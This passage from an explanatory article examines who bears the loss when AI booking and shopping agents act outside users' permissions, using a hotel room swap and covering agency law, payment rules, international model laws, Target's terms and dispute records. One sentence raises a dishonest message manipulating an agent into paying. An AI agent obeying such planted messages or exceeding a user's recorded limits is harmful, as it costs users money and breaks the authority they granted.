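Withdrawing the permission comes too late if the agent has already accepted a change outside the limits. Suppose a guest has booked a refundable room for €480 and has told the agent to keep the booking refundable. The hotel offers a similar, non-refundable room for €450. The agent's model records the refund terms wrongly, and the agent accepts. The guest then falls ill, cancels and loses €450.

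The agent had no actual authority to give up the refund. Whether the guest must accept the new booking depends largely on what the hotel could reasonably believe about the agent's authority. If the hotel had received a mandate listing the refund as protected, it should have rejected the acceptance. If it saw only a valid login and a click on "accept", it has a better argument for holding the guest to the new booking.

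But the hotel may know little about what the guest allowed. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a merchant may see only a request from a recognised platform, without the user's instructions. A valid account and payment method show that the request is genuine, but they don't prove that the user authorised this outcome.

English law takes a similar approach. According to Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*, AI systems can't be parties to contracts, so a sale made by an AI agent binds the customer only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. The firm also warns that giving an agent the required consumer information may not be enough, because the law expects the consumer to understand it. A hotel that removes a refund right would therefore be wise to make sure the guest sees the new terms.

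Agency law may not apply to AI at all. A comment in the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. On that view, the guest would bear much more of the risk. The comment dates from 2006 and was written with much simpler programs in mind, so a court could decide that a system that interprets instructions and chooses between offers should be treated differently.

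Even if the original acceptance didn't bind the guest, their later behaviour could. A guest who learns about an unauthorised room swap and then uses the new room without objecting may have approved the swap after the event, which lawyers call ratification. The agent should therefore report a mistake as soon as it finds one, and the guest should object before using the room if possible.

If a human agent had exceeded their authority, the hotel might be able to claim its losses from them. An AI agent has no money, and US law can't hold it responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes. The hotel or the guest would have to claim from a person or company, most obviously the agent's provider.

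### Limits met, but a bad result

Some disputes arise even though the agent kept to every written limit. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the purchase met its rule on substitutes and stayed under the spending limit, but the user may never have meant to allow a new supplier or a delivery charge.

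*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, describes a flight that meets all of a traveller's stated conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs, collect bags and check them in again. The traveller could argue that the permission implicitly required a usable connection. Goodwin expects most disputes between users and providers to be about details that neither side specified.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." For standing permissions, this supports referring a change to the user when the agent would have to guess what an unstated condition means. It doesn't support letting users reject every result they dislike; for example, a guest who allowed any double room can't reasonably complain about the colour of the curtains.

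### How the payment method affects the loss

If the agent also makes a payment, banking law may protect the bank without resolving the dispute over the booking. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to a bank account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority. The consumer remains liable for the person's transfers until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them, according to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

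The CFPB's examples are a family member and a co-worker. Its definition of a person includes organisations but doesn't mention software, so whether an AI agent counts is open to argument. However, the agent's provider is an organisation, and Goodwin considers it largely settled that users are responsible whether they gave the credentials to a human or an AI.

The rules do protect a consumer if someone obtained the access through fraud or robbery, which would include tricking the guest into revealing a password. It is less clear whether they protect a guest who willingly gave access to a genuine agent, if a dishonest message then manipulated that agent into paying.

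| US payment | Main rule | Who is likely to bear the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| Debit from a consumer's bank account | The payment counts as authorised even if the agent exceeded its limits, until the bank has notice | The guest |
| Consumer credit card | Apparent authority can be enough, but the guest may dispute a service not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The hotel if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the guest |
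| Business payment or wire transfer | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The business customer |
| No payment | Payment rules don't apply | Whoever loses under contract or agency law |

The credit card is the best of these for a consumer, but its protection doesn't cover every bad swap. If the hotel provided the non-refundable room that the agent accepted, the guest may find it hard to show that the hotel failed to deliver. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections for mistakes by AI agents as murky.

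### Two international models

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, offers a way to deal with unexpected actions by automated systems. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who used the system for that purpose, so the agent's acceptance would initially count as the guest's.

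Under an exception in an optional article, the hotel may not rely on the acceptance if the guest could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the guest did not expect it. A guest who had told the hotel that the refund was protected could probably meet both conditions.

A guest who kept the limits secret so that the hotel couldn't exploit them would find the second condition harder to meet. One compromise is to disclose protected attributes, such as the refund right, while hiding numerical limits. Knowing that a guest would accept a room 10% smaller helps the hotel exploit the guest far more than knowing that they won't give up a refund.

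The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for lawmakers, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. They also start by treating the assistant's actions as the consumer's own, but they add duties for the companies that supply assistants. These duties matter because the consumer can't inspect or correct the software. Neither set is binding unless lawmakers adopt it, so a guest can't yet rely on either by itself.

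### Target's terms

Retailers can also try to settle in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes. Target changed its terms in March 2026 to cover shopping agents, and Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reported that customers would have to pay for any such mistake, including buying the wrong item.

Target's own wording is less absolute. Target treats an agent's actions as authorised by the customer if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside that scope. In a dispute, Target will consider the permissions in force at the time, evidence of authorisation, account protections and applicable law.

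Other parts of the same terms are broader. Customers accept responsibility for all activity under their account, including when they use an agent. Another sentence covers "actions taken by an Agentic Commerce Agent that you have authorized", but it isn't clear whether the customer must have authorised each action or only the agent. Target also disclaims responsibility for the conduct of third-party agents.

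Futurism's reading is therefore possible, but it leaves out the wording that helps customers. A customer would have a reasonable argument under these terms if their agent bought an $80 toaster despite a recorded $50 limit, but a much weaker one if they had approved "shopping" without a limit.

The terms mention placing orders, changing carts and starting returns, but not accepting changes that Target proposes. A retailer that wants agents to accept such changes should specify what happens when an acceptance breaks a limit, instead of extending rules written for purchases.

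### Records that would settle a dispute

Goodwin advises providers to keep a record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. A voice command or ticked box isn't enough by itself. According to Goodwin, Visa's rules already require providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and preserve transaction records.

The agent's log should already hold the hotel's proposal, the booking before and after, the permission in force and the result of each test. To settle a dispute over the €450 room, it would also help to have:

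- proof that the guest approved each version of the permission
- the fields the agent extracted from the proposal
- which software sent the acceptance, and with which credentials
- any withdrawal, and the hotel's acknowledgement
- the agent's report to the guest, and the guest's objection

These records could show where the mistake happened. If the hotel's proposal listed the room as refundable, the hotel supplied false information. If the proposal was correct but the agent recorded it wrongly, the provider's software failed. If the guest had never protected the refund, the agent may have done what the permission allowed.

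Each side should sign what it sends and keep what it receives, as with the signed mandates in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, so that the provider's private log isn't the only record of events.

Timestamps from different computers may not show which event came first. If the hotel's clock runs ten minutes slow, it would log a swap accepted at 15:25 as 15:15, making it appear to come before a block that the provider recorded at 15:20. Zhu and Wang avoid this by recording the block and the accepted actions in the same log at the hotel. The order of entries then shows whether the hotel accepted the swap before or after the block.

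Missing records should count against whoever was supposed to keep them. FBT Gibbons expects that if a system can't reconstruct how an instruction led to a purchase, the party best placed to reconstruct it may bear the consequences. Such a rule would give providers a reason to keep good logs and stop a hotel from benefiting by deleting its original proposal.

### Putting the booking back

After a wrongful swap, the hotel should first offer to give the guest back the fourth-floor room if it is still free. If it isn't, the hotel could offer another room that meets the guest's limits, and then compensation. In the €450 case, the simplest remedy is to restore the refund right, which would cost the hotel little if it could still resell the room.

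The agent needs authority to help correct a wrongful change. Zhu and Wang treat reversing an earlier action as a separate task that requires its own authorisation. If "revoke" removes all the agent's access, the agent may be unable to read the booking or use the guest's right to undo the swap. The app should therefore offer to let the agent keep a narrow permission to view the booking and reverse changes made under the old permission. This permission should not let the agent accept anything new or pay any charge.

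### Sharing the loss

Users have a good argument for not bearing every loss, because they can state limits and read reports but can't test the model or prevent an error inside the provider's software. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argues that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Zhang and Xu's model supports the attorney's position, because a provider in the model invests too little in safety when others bear some of the harm.

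Institutions can fairly object that they need to rely on an acceptance. For example, a hotel that has moved a guest may already have sold the old room. Goodwin and Pinsent Masons both warn that some customers will blame the agent for purchases they simply regret. Large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the provider, but small hotels have less bargaining power.

That argument is much weaker if the hotel caused the mistake. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to its autonomous agents. If a hotel's automated system describes the loss of a refund as an "upgrade", the hotel shouldn't be able to blame the software.

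Providers can object that unlimited liability would make their agents ask about everything or cost much more. They also can't know about conditions that users never mention. These are reasonable objections to making providers pay for every disappointing result, but not to making them pay when the agent breaks a recorded limit.

The fairest division would depend on who could most easily have prevented the loss:

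| What happened | Who should normally pay |
|---|---|
| The swap met clear limits, but the guest regrets it | The guest, after any undo period |
| The agent broke a limit that the hotel couldn't see | The provider |
| The hotel could see that the acceptance broke a limit | The hotel |
| The hotel's proposal was false or misleading | The hotel |
| The guest withdrew, but the provider didn't tell the hotel | The provider |
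| The hotel applied a swap after it had received the withdrawal and had time to act | The hotel |

The hotel and the provider may share the blame, as when the hotel sends a misleading proposal and the provider's software accepts it without checking it properly. The guest shouldn't have to work out how much each is to blame before getting help. The provider could compensate the guest first and then recover the hotel's share, much as a UK bank refunds a mistaken direct debit and reclaims the money from the company.

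Providers would probably limit this promise to the value of the booking plus reasonable extra costs. That would cover the €450 room, but not a business deal that fell through because the guest had nowhere to stay. Guests with that much at stake should have the agent ask them before accepting any swap.
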